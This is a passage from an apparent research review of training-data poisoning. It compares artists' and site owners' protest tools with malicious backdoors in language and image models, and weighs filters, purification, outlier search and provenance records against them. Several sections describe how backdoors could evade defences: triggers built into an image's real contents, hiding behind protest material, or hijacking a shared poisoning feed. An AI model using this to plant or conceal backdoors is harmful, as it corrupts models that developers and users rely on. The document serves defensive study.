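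Some poisoned documents did better on quality filters than their originals because the attack made them look more like good text. SUDO replaces brief refusals with fluent answers, and TrojanPuzzle makes short files longer. Under the Gopher quality rules alone, the pass rate for poisoned TrojanPuzzle files was 8.3 to 10 percentage points higher than for clean ones. That gap is larger than any in the table, but the Gopher rules are meant for prose, and StarCoder2's pipeline for code doesn't use them. FineWeb-Edu's learned classifier also barely distinguished SUDO's harmful answers from the refusals they replaced, with average scores of 0.93 and 0.95.

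Three attacks are a small sample, however many documents each contains. If the filters reliably caught a third of all kinds of attack, they would still miss all three in a random sample about 30% of the time. These three also weren't typical of poisoned web pages. SUDO's documents are assistant training data, which developers often get from contractors and wouldn't normally pass through a web pipeline. The test didn't include the attack in which 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A perplexity filter might work better against that attack because its documents contain random text.

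Rewriting pages damages text triggers much more than filtering does, and it disabled nearly all of them in tests by Graf and colleagues. This protection is also a side effect, because developers rewrite pages to improve their training data, largely for reasons unrelated to protest.

### Detectors that recognise one tool

A developer can check images for the marks of a known protest tool, or process every image to disturb any fine pattern. These two approaches affect backdoors very differently.

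LightShed detects Nightshade pictures, and its makers trained it on examples they produced by running Nightshade. A backdoor attacker doesn't release the trigger, so a developer can't make examples of it in advance. Martin and colleagues conclude from LightShed's success that existing protections all belong to a fairly small family of structured patterns. LightShed would probably miss a trigger outside that family, such as a coloured square in one corner, though nobody appears to have tested this.

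Caption matching might work better against crude backdoors than against the protest pictures. In most of the attacks that Huang and colleagues studied, the attacker adds a trigger to an unrelated picture and gives it a caption such as "a photo of a banana". Caption matching caught most crudely mislabelled pictures in the Nightshade experiments, so it would probably catch many backdoor pictures with false captions, as long as the matching model did not have the backdoor too. It would do little against an attacker who added the trigger only to real pictures of bananas.

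### Purification as a defence against backdoors

Purification can remove a pattern that nobody has recognised. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, whether that detail comes from Glaze, a backdoor attacker or the camera. Diffusion purification adds random noise to a picture, which hides faint patterns, and then uses an image model to remove the noise. Because the model was trained on ordinary pictures, it tends to restore ordinary content and leave out the pattern. *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes itself as the first work to use this method against backdoors.

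The most relevant experiments purify training pictures before the model learns from them. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned. One of the attacks was Narcissus, which adds a faint pattern to correctly labelled pictures.

| Purification | Narcissus success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 94.9% |
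| JPEG compression | 1.8% | 92.9% |
| Diffusion model | 1.6% | 91.0% |
| PUREVQ-GAN | 1.6% | 94.6% |

PUREVQ-GAN divides a picture into a grid and replaces the features in each cell with the closest of 512 learned prototypes. A faint perturbation is usually too weak to change which prototype is closest, so it disappears when PUREVQ-GAN rebuilds the picture. This worked even though it was trained on the poisoned dataset, presumably because 99% of the pictures were clean.

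These results fit the hopeful view well, since JPEG compression is also one of the simplest things a developer might try on cloaked pictures. But the attack was unreliable even without a defence, when its success rate had a standard deviation of 34 points. Branch and colleagues also recommend purifying the pictures that the finished model receives, so the table may not show the effect of cleaning the training data alone.

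*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combines purification with detection. Its software repeatedly adds noise to each training picture and removes it again, and asks a model trained on the poisoned data to classify the results. The model should classify a clean picture of a bird as a bird throughout, but it may classify a poisoned one as an aeroplane, the attacker's chosen label, until the trigger has gone. The software then replaces the poisoned picture with a purified version and corrects its label. On CIFAR-10, attack success rates for the resulting models were 11 to 85 percentage points lower than for models produced using four earlier methods of cleaning a dataset.

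The corrected label matters because purification alone would stop the model from learning a trigger but leave a picture of a bird labelled as an aeroplane. If a developer purified captioned web pictures but kept the captions, this kind of backdoor poison would become ordinary mislabelled data, which a model can usually tolerate in small amounts.

### Why faint triggers are fragile, and when they aren't

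Yang, Jia and colleagues, in *SampDetox*, measured how much noise different triggers can withstand. They applied ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 pictures each and gave every poisoned picture two scores. The first was the visibility of the trigger:

v = (1 − SSIM) ÷ 2

SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, here the picture with and without the trigger. If they are identical, SSIM is 1 and v is 0. To get the other score, the team mixed the poisoned picture with random noise:

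mixture = (1 − η) × picture + η × noise

They recorded the value of η (eta) at which the model stopped giving the attacker's answer. At η = 0.1, the mixture is nine parts picture to one part noise. All triggers with a visibility below 0.13 failed at an η below 0.18. *BDFirewall* (2025), which presents another purification method, also describes low-visibility triggers as "inherently fragile".

Yang and colleagues also prove that adding noise in this way makes a poisoned picture and its clean original steadily harder to tell apart. Enough noise therefore erases any trigger, but it also erases the picture. Their method first applies light noise everywhere and restores the picture. It then looks for areas that don't match how they looked before the noise, which may contain a visible trigger, and applies heavy noise only there.

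The rule that faint triggers are fragile has an exception. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) compared six purifiers on backdoored models. They purified only the pictures they gave to the finished models, not the training data. The table shows how often the attack still worked on 256 × 256 pixel images from Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes.

| Trigger | No defence | DataElixir | SampDetox | SemPurify |
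|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Small patch made to withstand physical changes | 69.1% | 46.2% | 31.1% | 7.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.8% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 84.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 6.1% |

DataElixir and SampDetox hardly affected the faint noise, although both had cut the success rate of the same kind of attack to below 1% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so a method that works on them may fail on images of a realistic size. DataElixir also leaves an image unchanged if it doesn't detect a trigger, and Yu and colleagues ran it only on test images, whereas its makers designed it mainly for training data.

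This exception weakens most of the evidence for purification, because so much of it comes from tests on tiny images. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the backdoor defences they reviewed were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

SemPurify did better on the larger pictures. It blurs each picture and has a text-to-image model restore it, guided by tags and more detailed features that a separate model extracted beforehand. It also worked on models other than simple classifiers. For a backdoored CLIP model, it cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 0.2% on one dataset and from 99.3% to 3.2% on another. For a model that sharpens pictures, it reduced the output's similarity to the attacker's target image from 0.86 to 0.20.

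None of these experiments used a purifier on a web-scale training set, and cost would affect whether anyone did so. SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. At $4 per processor-hour, cleaning 5 billion pictures would cost about $2.8 million. SampDetox took 12.2 seconds per picture, which would bring the cost to about $68 million.

A developer who only wanted to deal with Glaze and Nightshade would first run a detector that needs little compute and then purify only the flagged images, so a backdoor image that the detector missed would never be purified. Removing backdoors as a side benefit therefore depends largely on purifying every image, which developers have little reason to do if protest material is their only concern.

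### Triggers that purification should leave in place

A purifier is supposed to keep the contents of a picture, so it should also keep a trigger that is part of those contents. If the trigger were an ordinary yellow umbrella, SemPurify's tagging model would probably list "umbrella", and the text-to-image model would then use that tag to restore the umbrella. This doesn't happen with a small patch. When Yu and colleagues tagged a poisoned photograph of a church, the tags still described a church, and none referred to the patch or to the attacker's chosen label, "dog". The faint cartoons in their tests have a recognisable subject, but the attack blends them weakly over the whole picture, so results with them are weak evidence about a solid object such as the umbrella.

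*ODPure* (2026) tested various image corruptions on a model that locates objects in pictures, using a visible chessboard pattern of 29 × 29 pixels as the trigger. Some corruptions disabled the trigger much more effectively than others. A developer who chose a corruption because it removed Glaze's perturbations therefore could not assume that it would also disable a chessboard trigger.

Other defences target visible triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) removes objects from a picture one at a time and checks whether the model changes its answer. In one picture, removing a computer mouse or a sheet of paper made no difference, but removing a yellow square did, which identified the square as the trigger. The method requires a model that already contains the backdoor. It also wouldn't work against Nightshade, because Nightshade's perturbation is spread across the picture and can't be removed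 as an object.

Some attacks put no trigger in the training pictures, so cleaning those pictures can't remove it. In the label-only attack that Dey and Islam studied, the trigger appears only when the attacker uses the finished model. Cleaning the pictures that users submit might help, because one of the triggers Dey and Islam tested is a faint ripple that changes no pixel by more than 6 of 255 brightness levels.

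The same limit applies to triggers in captions. If an attacker links a phrase in the captions to a certain kind of picture, purifying the pixels leaves both the phrase and the picture's subject intact. None of these purification studies tested a caption phrase or a natural object as a trigger, so the claim that such triggers survive is an inference from how purifiers work.

### Searching a real dataset for backdoors

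Searching for outliers is a way to look for suspicious training examples without assuming a particular tool or trigger. Huang and colleagues' method finds pictures with few close neighbours in a CLIP model's feature space. They tried it on the web dataset CC3M, both with and without planted poison.

Detectors built for ordinary classifiers often fail on captioned pictures. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for examples that a model learns unusually easily, had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.64 on ten attacks when CLIP used ResNet-50, which is worse than guessing on some of them. Another detector, Cognitive Distillation, scored at least 0.95 on nine attacks but only 0.49 on the one that left the captions correct. It also took 11.2 hours, compared with 15 minutes for the outlier search. Since even filters designed to catch backdoors may fail when the data changes, it would be surprising if filters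 designed for protest material happened to catch them well.

The team ranked the pictures in the original, unpoisoned CC3M by how unusual they were and found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor by looking through the top of the list by hand. The cake pictures make up about 0.035% of the pairs they could download, more than three times the 0.01% that was enough for a deliberate attack with a patch.

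Both the team's own model and the public CLIP model, which other people had trained on the larger dataset CC12M, had learned the cake as a trigger. In the team's model, the recovered pattern worked on 92.4% of unrelated test photographs.

A stock photograph that many websites reuse could cause such a backdoor without any attacker. Huang and colleagues don't report finding a deliberate backdoor in CC3M. But they inspected only the most unusual pictures, so they could have missed an attack that their search ranked lower.

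### Would the search flag Nightshade pictures?

CC3M dates from 2018, before Glaze and Nightshade, and the researchers didn't plant any Nightshade pictures in it themselves. We can therefore only infer whether their search would find such pictures, and most of the evidence suggests that it would miss many of them.

The search relies on a shared trigger, which Nightshade pictures don't have. A treated painting of a dog and a treated photograph of a car have different subjects, captions and perturbations.

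Nightshade also targets a different encoder from CLIP. CLIP may still place a treated image of a dog among other dog images, as the network that Martin and colleagues examined appears to do. The treated image would then have many close neighbours and an unremarkable score.

Running the search in the image generator's own feature space might not help either, because the treated dog picture lies close to cats there. If the dataset contains many cats, the picture again has many close neighbours, and a search that ignores captions would find nothing unusual about it. A check that compared captions would have a better chance, because it could flag a picture captioned "dog" whose neighbours are nearly all captioned "cat". Dey and Islam's neighbour test compares labels in this way, but they tried it on unaltered pictures.

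However, the search also found poison that used no trigger, with an AUROC of nearly 1 on ResNet-50. But that attack repeats one picture with many different captions, so the copies lie close together in the feature space, much as pictures with a shared trigger do. Artists who use Nightshade treat many different pictures, so the result may not apply to their work.

Researchers could settle the question at fairly low cost by adding a few hundred Nightshade pictures to CC3M, training a CLIP model on the result and running the search. If the search ranked those pictures near the top, developers could use it to find both protest material and malicious backdoors.

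### Filters and threats compared

In the table below, "measured" means researchers have tested the filter on that kind of material, "inferred" means the prediction is based on how the filter works, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to make a prediction. Pixel triggers are patterns or small patches added to a picture, and text triggers include words in captions. Purification is the only method with large measured effects on both protest material and backdoors.

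| Filter | Protest images | Tarpit text | Faulty code | Pixel triggers | Text triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rules and classifiers | Inferred: no effect | Measured: remove over 93% of Nepenthes and Iocaine pages, but far fewer from one homemade tarpit | Measured: remove about 6%, nearly the same as for real code | Inferred: no effect | Measured: little effect on three attacks |
| Perplexity filter | Inferred: no effect | Measured: removes about 99% of Nepenthes pages | Unknown | Inferred: no effect | Measured: small effect on one attack |
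| Rewriting by a language model | Inferred: no effect | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: no effect | Measured: disables 93% to 99% in three attacks |
| Caption matching | Measured: catches 47% of Nightshade pictures | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: catches many with false captions, few with true ones | Unknown |
| Detector for one tool, such as LightShed | Measured: catches 99.98% of Nightshade pictures | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: misses most | Inferred: no effect |
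| Purification | Measured: weakens Glaze and Mist. Inferred: weakens Nightshade | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Measured: disables most, with some clear failures | Inferred: no effect |
| Outlier search with CLIP | Inferred: misses many Nightshade pictures | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: no effect | Measured: AUROC of 0.97 or more with ResNet-50 | Unknown |

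## Can protest material make malicious backdoors harder to find?

Protest material could also make backdoors harder for developers to find. It could cause false alarms, contaminate the "clean" examples used to set up detectors, provide an innocent explanation for real attacks, or change how a backdoor forms during training. No published experiment appears to have put protest material and a backdoor in the same training set and measured whether the backdoor became harder to find. The evidence on all four effects comes from related research, and some of it suggests the opposite.

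### More false alarms

Suppose a developer has 1 billion documents, 250 of them malicious, and a detector with 90% recall, which means that it flags 90% of the malicious ones. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless documents. The detector then flags 225 malicious documents and about 100,000 harmless ones, so

share of flags that are real = 225 ÷ (225 + 100,000) ≈ 0.22%

or about one in 445.

The table shows what happens when the dataset also contains protest documents and the detector flags half of them. The last column gives the chance that a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen flagged documents will see at least one that is malicious.

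| Protest documents added | Documents flagged | Share of flags that are real | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,225 | 0.22% | 89.6% |
| 564, the number found in Common Crawl | 100,507 | 0.22% | 89.5% |
| 1 million | 600,225 | 0.04% | 31.3% |

The 564 known protest documents make malicious backdoors almost no harder to find. A million would make the search much harder, but protest material would then make up one in every thousand documents, about 2,600 times the known rate in Common Crawl, even when that rate includes the Iocaine pages.

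The result also depends heavily on how often the detector flags protest material. If it flagged protest documents at the same 0.01% rate as other harmless documents, a million of them would add only 100 false alarms. A developer can also remove obvious junk before running the detector. If a perplexity filter removed 99% of a million Nepenthes pages and the detector flagged half of the rest, 0.21% of all flags would be for malicious documents.

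False alarms matter mainly when somebody has to investigate them. A developer who deletes every flagged document loses 0.06% of the dataset instead of 0.01%, and most of the extra loss is protest material. Only 25 malicious documents remain, and in the 250-document experiment even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. Investigators don't need to read every flagged document, because the documents in a backdoor attack share a trigger. A reviewer who recognises the trigger in one document can search the dataset for the others, including those the detector missed.

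Protest material could do more damage when a developer deletes a fixed number of documents, starting with the most suspicious. If the quota is 100,000 and 50,000 protest documents rank above the malicious ones, the protest documents use up half the quota, and some malicious documents may stay in the dataset. The developer could raise the quota, but would then lose more clean data.

The problem could be larger for pictures, because far more people use tools that treat pictures than tools that treat text. Rough estimates from download counts put the treated share of a large web collection between about 0.02% and 1.8%, or between 176,000 and 17.6 million in 1 billion pictures. If a detector flagged half of the treated pictures, 0.12% of its flags would point to malicious backdoors at the lower estimate, and 0.0025% at the upper one. The upper estimate is probably too high, and a CLIP-based search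 would probably overlook many Nightshade pictures, which would mean fewer false alarms.

### Concentration in one style or topic

Developers often search for poison within one class of pictures or one topic, where a modest amount of protest material can greatly reduce the share of flagged items that are malicious. Suppose all 250 malicious documents concern one little-used programming library, and the dataset has 100,000 documents about it. The same detector would flag 225 malicious documents and about 10 harmless ones, so 96% of the flagged documents would be malicious. If 2,000 protest documents covered the same library and the detector flagged half of them, that share would fall to 18%. The same 2,000 documents scattered over the whole dataset would leave the malicious share of all flagged documents at 0.22%.

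Real protest text is spread unevenly across topics. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, although nobody has measured how much of it concerns any one library. Artists who use Nightshade may also concentrate on a popular character or style.

A cluster of protest material would cause a further problem for some detectors. Activation clustering, one of the methods tested in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024), sorts the examples in each class into two groups according to the model's internal activity. If the groups are clearly distinct, it deletes the smaller one. Suppose a class of watercolour portraits contains thousands of ordinary pictures, 500 pictures treated with Nightshade and 50 with a backdoor trigger. The method might separate the Nightshade pictures from everything else and leave the backdoor pictures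 in the larger group. This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Concentrated protest material might make some attacks easier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks, each meant to make a model misclassify one particular picture of an aeroplane. About 59% worked in every trial, but 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The easiest targets were generally pictures that clean models had classified inconsistently during training. If protest material made models classify pictures in one art style less consistently, more of those pictures might become easy targets. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and they left out backdoor attacks, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

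### "Clean" examples that aren't clean

Many detectors compare new data with a reference set that the developer believes is harmless. If protest material gets into that set, the detector may treat unusual items as normal.

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Organic or Diffused* that the protest tool Glaze can make a detector built for another purpose less accurate. The team included several of Glaze's makers. They tested detectors that distinguish human art from AI-generated pictures, using 280 human artworks and 350 AI pictures, with and without Glaze at its high setting. Glaze reduced the accuracy of Hive, the most accurate detector, from 98.03% to 80.81%.

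Most of the new mistakes were AI pictures that Hive misclassified as human art. The share of AI pictures misclassified this way rose from 3.2% to 32.4%, while the share of human artworks misclassified as AI rose only from zero to 3.2%. Ordinary digital noise had a smaller effect. Hive correctly classified 88.7% of the noisy AI pictures, compared with 67.6% of those treated with Glaze.

Ha and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' training data, which probably contained few Glazed pictures, most of them by human artists. Hive may therefore have learned to associate Glaze's marks with human work. A backdoor detector could make a similar mistake if its reference set contained many harmless Glazed pictures, because it might learn to treat faint, regular perturbations as safe. But this experiment altered the pictures given to trained detectors. It did not contaminate reference data or involve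 backdoors.

Later work tested contaminated reference data directly. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied a method that gives each item a score for how unusual it is and then calculates

p = (1 + number of reference items that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + n)

where n is the size of the reference set. The developer flags an item if p is at or below a chosen limit. With a clean reference set, a limit of 0.01 keeps the false-positive rate to about 1%.

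Suppose there are 999 reference items, and four score at least as high as a new, malicious one. Then p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005, and the developer flags the malicious item. If 30 of the lower-scoring reference items are replaced by odd items that the developer hasn't noticed and that score higher than the malicious one, p rises to 0.035 and the malicious item passes.

Contamination reduced detection in tests on six image datasets. The table gives the results for a limit of 0.01. The last two columns show how many times more outliers the method caught than it did with the contaminated set.

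| Outliers in the reference set | False-positive rate | Gain with a fully clean set | Gain after checking 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 1.79 times |

Contamination therefore produced fewer false alarms and more misses, the opposite effect from adding protest documents to the data being examined. At 5% contamination, the method caught only about half as many outliers as it should have.

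The last column shows a remedy that takes little work, in which a person checks the 50 most unusual reference items and removes the real outliers. Deleting the most unusual items without checking them also removed ordinary items, which raised the false-positive rate to between 1.7% and 3.6%. Checking 50 random items and using only the clean ones caught nothing, because p can never fall below about 0.02 with so few reference items.

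In these tests, the outliers in the reference set came from the same source as the ones the method was meant to catch. Protest material would hide backdoors in this way only if the detector rated it at least as unusual as the backdoor items. Two of the three contamination rates were also higher than 1.8%, the generous estimate of the share of web pictures that are treated.

Other methods can fail with much less contamination. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images, using 100 clean images as a reference. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned examples. When one of the 100 reference images was poisoned, it caught only 3.11%, whereas deleting half the dataset at random would remove about 50%.

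The other four methods were less fragile, although Zeng and colleagues write in their summary that all five they tested failed at under 1% contamination, a claim Han and colleagues repeat. For one backdoor-removal method, 8 poisoned examples in 1,000 raised the attack's success rate from 12.6% to 81.8%. For another, 30 in 1,000 raised it from 18.8% to 62.7%. A method for handling wrong labels lost about nine points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 reference examples were mislabelled.

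If a developer picked 100 web pictures at random as a reference set, the chance of including at least one treated picture would be about 2% on the low estimate and 83% on the high one. Including one would not necessarily make the detector fail, because the poisoned reference picture in the wave-pattern test came from the same kind of attack the detector was looking for, whereas a Glazed portrait contains no backdoor trigger. But Glaze does leave regular wave patterns in a picture, so this detector would be a good one to test with protest material.

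Labelled protest pictures can also help a detector. Han and colleagues point out that a detector with only clean examples has to treat every deviation as suspect, while verified poisoned examples show which deviations to look for. A developer can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures and add the results to the reference set as a separate group. The detector might then distinguish protest pictures from both clean pictures and unfamiliar poisoned ones.

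### Real attacks dismissed as protest

An analyst who finds 300 strange pages on a hobbyist's website and learns that the owner runs a tarpit will usually be right to close the case. But if 99 of every 100 such cases are protest and one is an attack, an analyst who closes them all will miss every attack despite being right 99% of the time.

Protest material could make malicious backdoors harder to find because some attacks resemble it. A hurried reader could mistake the gibberish from the 250-document experiment for tarpit output. Faulty code from Poison Fountain can also look like code that someone has deliberately made insecure.

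Poison Fountain's output changes with every request, which can also make it hard to confirm that a page came from there. Zhang and colleagues had to identify its output through crawl records, which show the site that sent a page but not who chose its content.

It would be hard to measure how often analysts mistake an attack for a protest, because their notes would describe the attack as a protest. The Hive result is a loose parallel, since a mark associated with human artists probably helped AI pictures pass as human art. However, a classifier made that mistake, and a human investigator can look at more evidence.

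Mistaking backdoor pages for protest material matters if the developer keeps them as harmless, or deletes them without looking for the same trigger on other sites and in the training data of earlier models. A quick search for repeated phrases would catch many such mistakes. Poison Fountain's individual errors rarely repeat, so a rare phrase that recurs across dozens of supposed protest pages would be a good reason to investigate them again.

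### A shared feed as a supply-chain risk

Poison Fountain creates a supply-chain risk for the websites that relay its output, because a fault or break-in at this one supplier could affect them all. Its developer has posted configurations for the web servers Nginx and Apache, the hosting platform Netlify and others, along with a mirror on the Tor anonymity network. According to Zhang and colleagues, all the documented configurations use the same feed.

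These sites' owners don't inspect the pages they pass on, so anyone who controls the feed, including an intruder, could replace ordinary errors with documents that share a trigger. This is an inference from how the service works, but the developer's 11 updates in early 2026 reached participating sites the same way.

A backdoor that arrived through protest material would be harder to trace than one from a single strange website. The pages would come from many unrelated owners and differ in wording, and each owner could explain the false text as protest. An investigator who later visited the same addresses would get new pages, so the crawler's stored copies might be the only evidence.

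Poison Fountain's known reach is small for now. Common Crawl stored four of the feed's text documents in the first half of 2026, all from the developer's own site. FineWeb's filters keep about 13% of the feed's text, so a crawler would have to store roughly 1,900 text pages for 250 to get through. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected many more pages than Common Crawl did.

Zhang and colleagues do not describe a takeover of the feed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. In their audit, they looked for false facts and programming errors rather than shared triggers. They also checked only responses from August 2026, so they could not have found a brief change in an earlier month.

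### Several poisons in one model

Experiments that plant several backdoors in one model give the best indication of how different poisons affect each other during training. In language models, separate backdoors can coexist with little interference. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on data containing three triggers, each in 150 poisoned examples. Each trigger worked as well as it did alone, to within about two percentage points.

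Similar triggers strengthened each other. When a Llama model learned only the trigger "James Bond", the word "James" alone produced the attacker's answer 42.7% of the time. When the model also learned triggers that it represented similarly, such as "Jim Bar", the rate rose to 70.9%. The rate was 52.1% with moderately similar triggers and 43.0% with the least similar ones. Protest documents without a trigger would be unlikely to strengthen a backdoor like this.

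Alex and colleagues found that combined attacks can also defeat the detectors. They put seven backdoor attacks into CIFAR-10 and six into a set of traffic-sign pictures, and the models learned all of them. One trigger, a single altered pixel, failed completely on its own on the traffic signs but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the others. With existing defences in place, the attacks still succeeded on average 64.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on the traffic signs.

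Neural Cleanse, one of these defences, can miss backdoors when many classes have them. For every class, it finds the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any picture to that class. If nine classes need a pattern of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 10, the tenth looks suspicious. But if six of the ten classes have backdoors and need about 10 pixels each, small patterns are normal, so none of the six stands out.

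This is the strongest evidence that one set of poisoned data can conceal another. But every attack in the experiment was a real backdoor, and their poisoned samples together made up 8% to 10% of the data. To produce the same effect, protest material would have to make many classes look as if they had backdoors. In addition, Neural Cleanse examines classifiers, whereas Nightshade targets image generators.

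Alex and colleagues designed a defence that tracks the model's error on each example during training and compares it with the pattern for 250 examples verified as clean. It cut the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs, but it also deleted 40% of the training data.

Other experiments found that poisons can weaken each other. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), one attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% alone to 45.3% with one rival and 10.0% with four. Much of this drop may be due to dilution, because the attackers split a fixed part of the dataset, and each of five attackers supplied only a fifth as much data as a lone attacker. When one of the five doubled its poisoning rate, its success rate rose to 53.3%. In the experiment by Alex and colleagues, every attack kept its full amount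 of poison, which could explain why the two studies disagree.

Research on collective action, in which people coordinate changes to their data to influence a system, is closer to protest. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, simulated two groups of job seekers. Each group planted its own signal in its members' CVs and changed the CVs' labels, so that a language model would assign any CV with that signal to the group's chosen occupation. The signal works like a backdoor trigger. In some cases, the groups' success rates fell from nearly 100% when each acted alone to about 25% when both acted.

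Karan and colleagues also describe a group that wants a system to work badly for everyone, which is the closest match to Poison Fountain. They left that kind of group out of their experiments, so the drop to 25% comes from two groups with specific goals.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) treats the training data as a mixture of ordinary data and each group's altered data. In simple form, this is

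P = (1 − Σα) · P₀ + Σ α · P_c

where P₀ is the ordinary data, P_c is one group's altered data and α is that group's share of the total. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives limits on each group's success from the groups' sizes and how well their goals align. Protest groups and backdoor attackers have unrelated goals, so protest material would probably act mostly as extra data. Adding 1 million protest documents to 1 billion others lowers a backdoor's share of the data by only a thousandth, and the number of backdoor documents matters much more than their share anyway.

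Poison can also protect a model, but only when the defender controls it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that creates poison during training and teaches the model to give the right answers despite it. This made the model less sensitive to poison from real attackers.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, developed a two-stage version for language models. They first added four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of nonsense words, to 4% of the training data. The aim was to make the model represent their triggers and the attacker's unknown one in the same way. They then trained the model further on 128 clean examples and copies of them with the defensive triggers, to minimise

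loss = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ(π(y | x_d) ÷ π(y_d | x_d))

Here x is an ordinary instruction, y is its correct answer, and CE measures the model's error on that pair. x_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the nonsense answer. π is the model's probability of giving an answer, σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The loss falls when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the nonsense answer, even with the trigger present.

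Before the defence was applied, four attacks that made Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters abusive worked 83.5% to 96.3% of the time. After both stages of the defence, none worked more than 0.9% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left three of the four above 80%. On another model, Qwen3-8B, the defence reduced accuracy at following instructions by 1 to 6 percentage points. The attackers had poisoned 20% of the data, far more than anyone is likely to manage on the open web.

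Protest material is unlikely to protect a model by accident in this way. Kim and Lee could train the model to ignore their triggers because they knew the triggers and the correct answer to every instruction. A developer who has unknowingly collected tarpit pages or cloaked pictures knows neither, and most of that material contains no trigger for the model to unlearn.

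## What would reduce both problems?

Filters that select documents by their form, or by how unusual they are, miss fluent falsehoods and many backdoors. A developer can also check where a document came from, whether its code and claims are correct, and whether its owner agreed to its use.

### Records of where data came from

A provenance record can hold a document's address, the time it was crawled and a hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. At 200 bytes per document, records for 10 billion documents would fill only 2 terabytes.

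These records would block one inexpensive way to insert backdoors. The expired-domain attack on a large image dataset would have cost about $60, by an estimate that Zhang and colleagues cite. If the dataset's compilers had stored a hash of each picture, anyone who downloaded it later could have rejected pictures that an attacker had replaced, though the same check would have rejected harmless pictures that a website had resized. After an attack, the records would help a developer find other documents from the same site and the models trained on them.

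An allowlist goes further, because the developer trains only on approved sources. This would exclude most tarpits, small sites that relay Poison Fountain, and pages an attacker publishes on a new domain. Strangers could still add poisoned text to an approved site, such as through a Wikipedia edit or a comment under a news article, and a contractor could still supply poisoned examples for fine-tuning.

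The main drawback of approving sites one at a time is lost data. A random sample of crawled pages includes almost as many sites as pages, so nobody could approve much of the web this way. A developer would probably keep large publishers and lose small sites on obscure subjects.

A less demanding compromise is to limit the number of pages taken from each unapproved site. With a limit of ten, only ten of the 495 distinct Nepenthes documents in Common Crawl would remain, and an attacker would need 25 sites to place 250 documents. Domains are cheap, so the limit would slow a determined attacker only a little.

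### Tarpit announcements as an exclusion list

People who run tarpits and poisoning services often announce them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use these announcements as a warning that doesn't depend on content.

However, a list based on the Reddit posts in their study would have missed most of the known material, because 88.5% of the distinct documents the team found in Common Crawl were on two Iocaine sites that no post disclosed. A developer could easily add the tools' own project sites to the list. Independent sites that relay Poison Fountain are harder to find, because their text has no fixed fingerprint. A company could look for them by visiting a site once as a crawler and once disguised as an ordinary browser, but site owners complain about disguised crawlers.

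An exclusion list would do almost nothing to stop backdoors, since attackers don't announce which pages they have poisoned. It would help only if an attacker took over Poison Fountain's feed, because a developer who had already excluded the sites relaying it would be safe from anything the attacker sent.

Keeping such a list takes little effort, but excluding a whole site also loses its genuine pages, such as the ordinary posts on a blog with a tarpit. People could also falsely report a rival's site. The list would work as an opt-out for site owners who only want to stay out of training, and they might no longer need the tarpit.

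### Running code and checking facts

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking imported APIs, program behaviour and factual claims in material that nobody has disclosed. Testing behaviour would catch more of Poison Fountain's faulty code than checking whether commands exist. For example, a test that stored a record and read it back would expose the program that saves an empty value instead of a real one.

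Somebody has to write that test, though, and many files on the web run only as part of a larger program. Developers would also have to run unknown code in isolation, in case it is malicious.

Language models could write tests and check facts, though they would have to be better judges than the six that Zhang and colleagues tried.

Checking all the training data with a language model would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, one pass over 10 trillion tokens would cost $1 million, and at $1 per million tokens it would cost $10 million. The check would improve the dataset even without any poisoning, because it would also find honest mistakes. However, a strict check might also throw out fiction, satire and old science.

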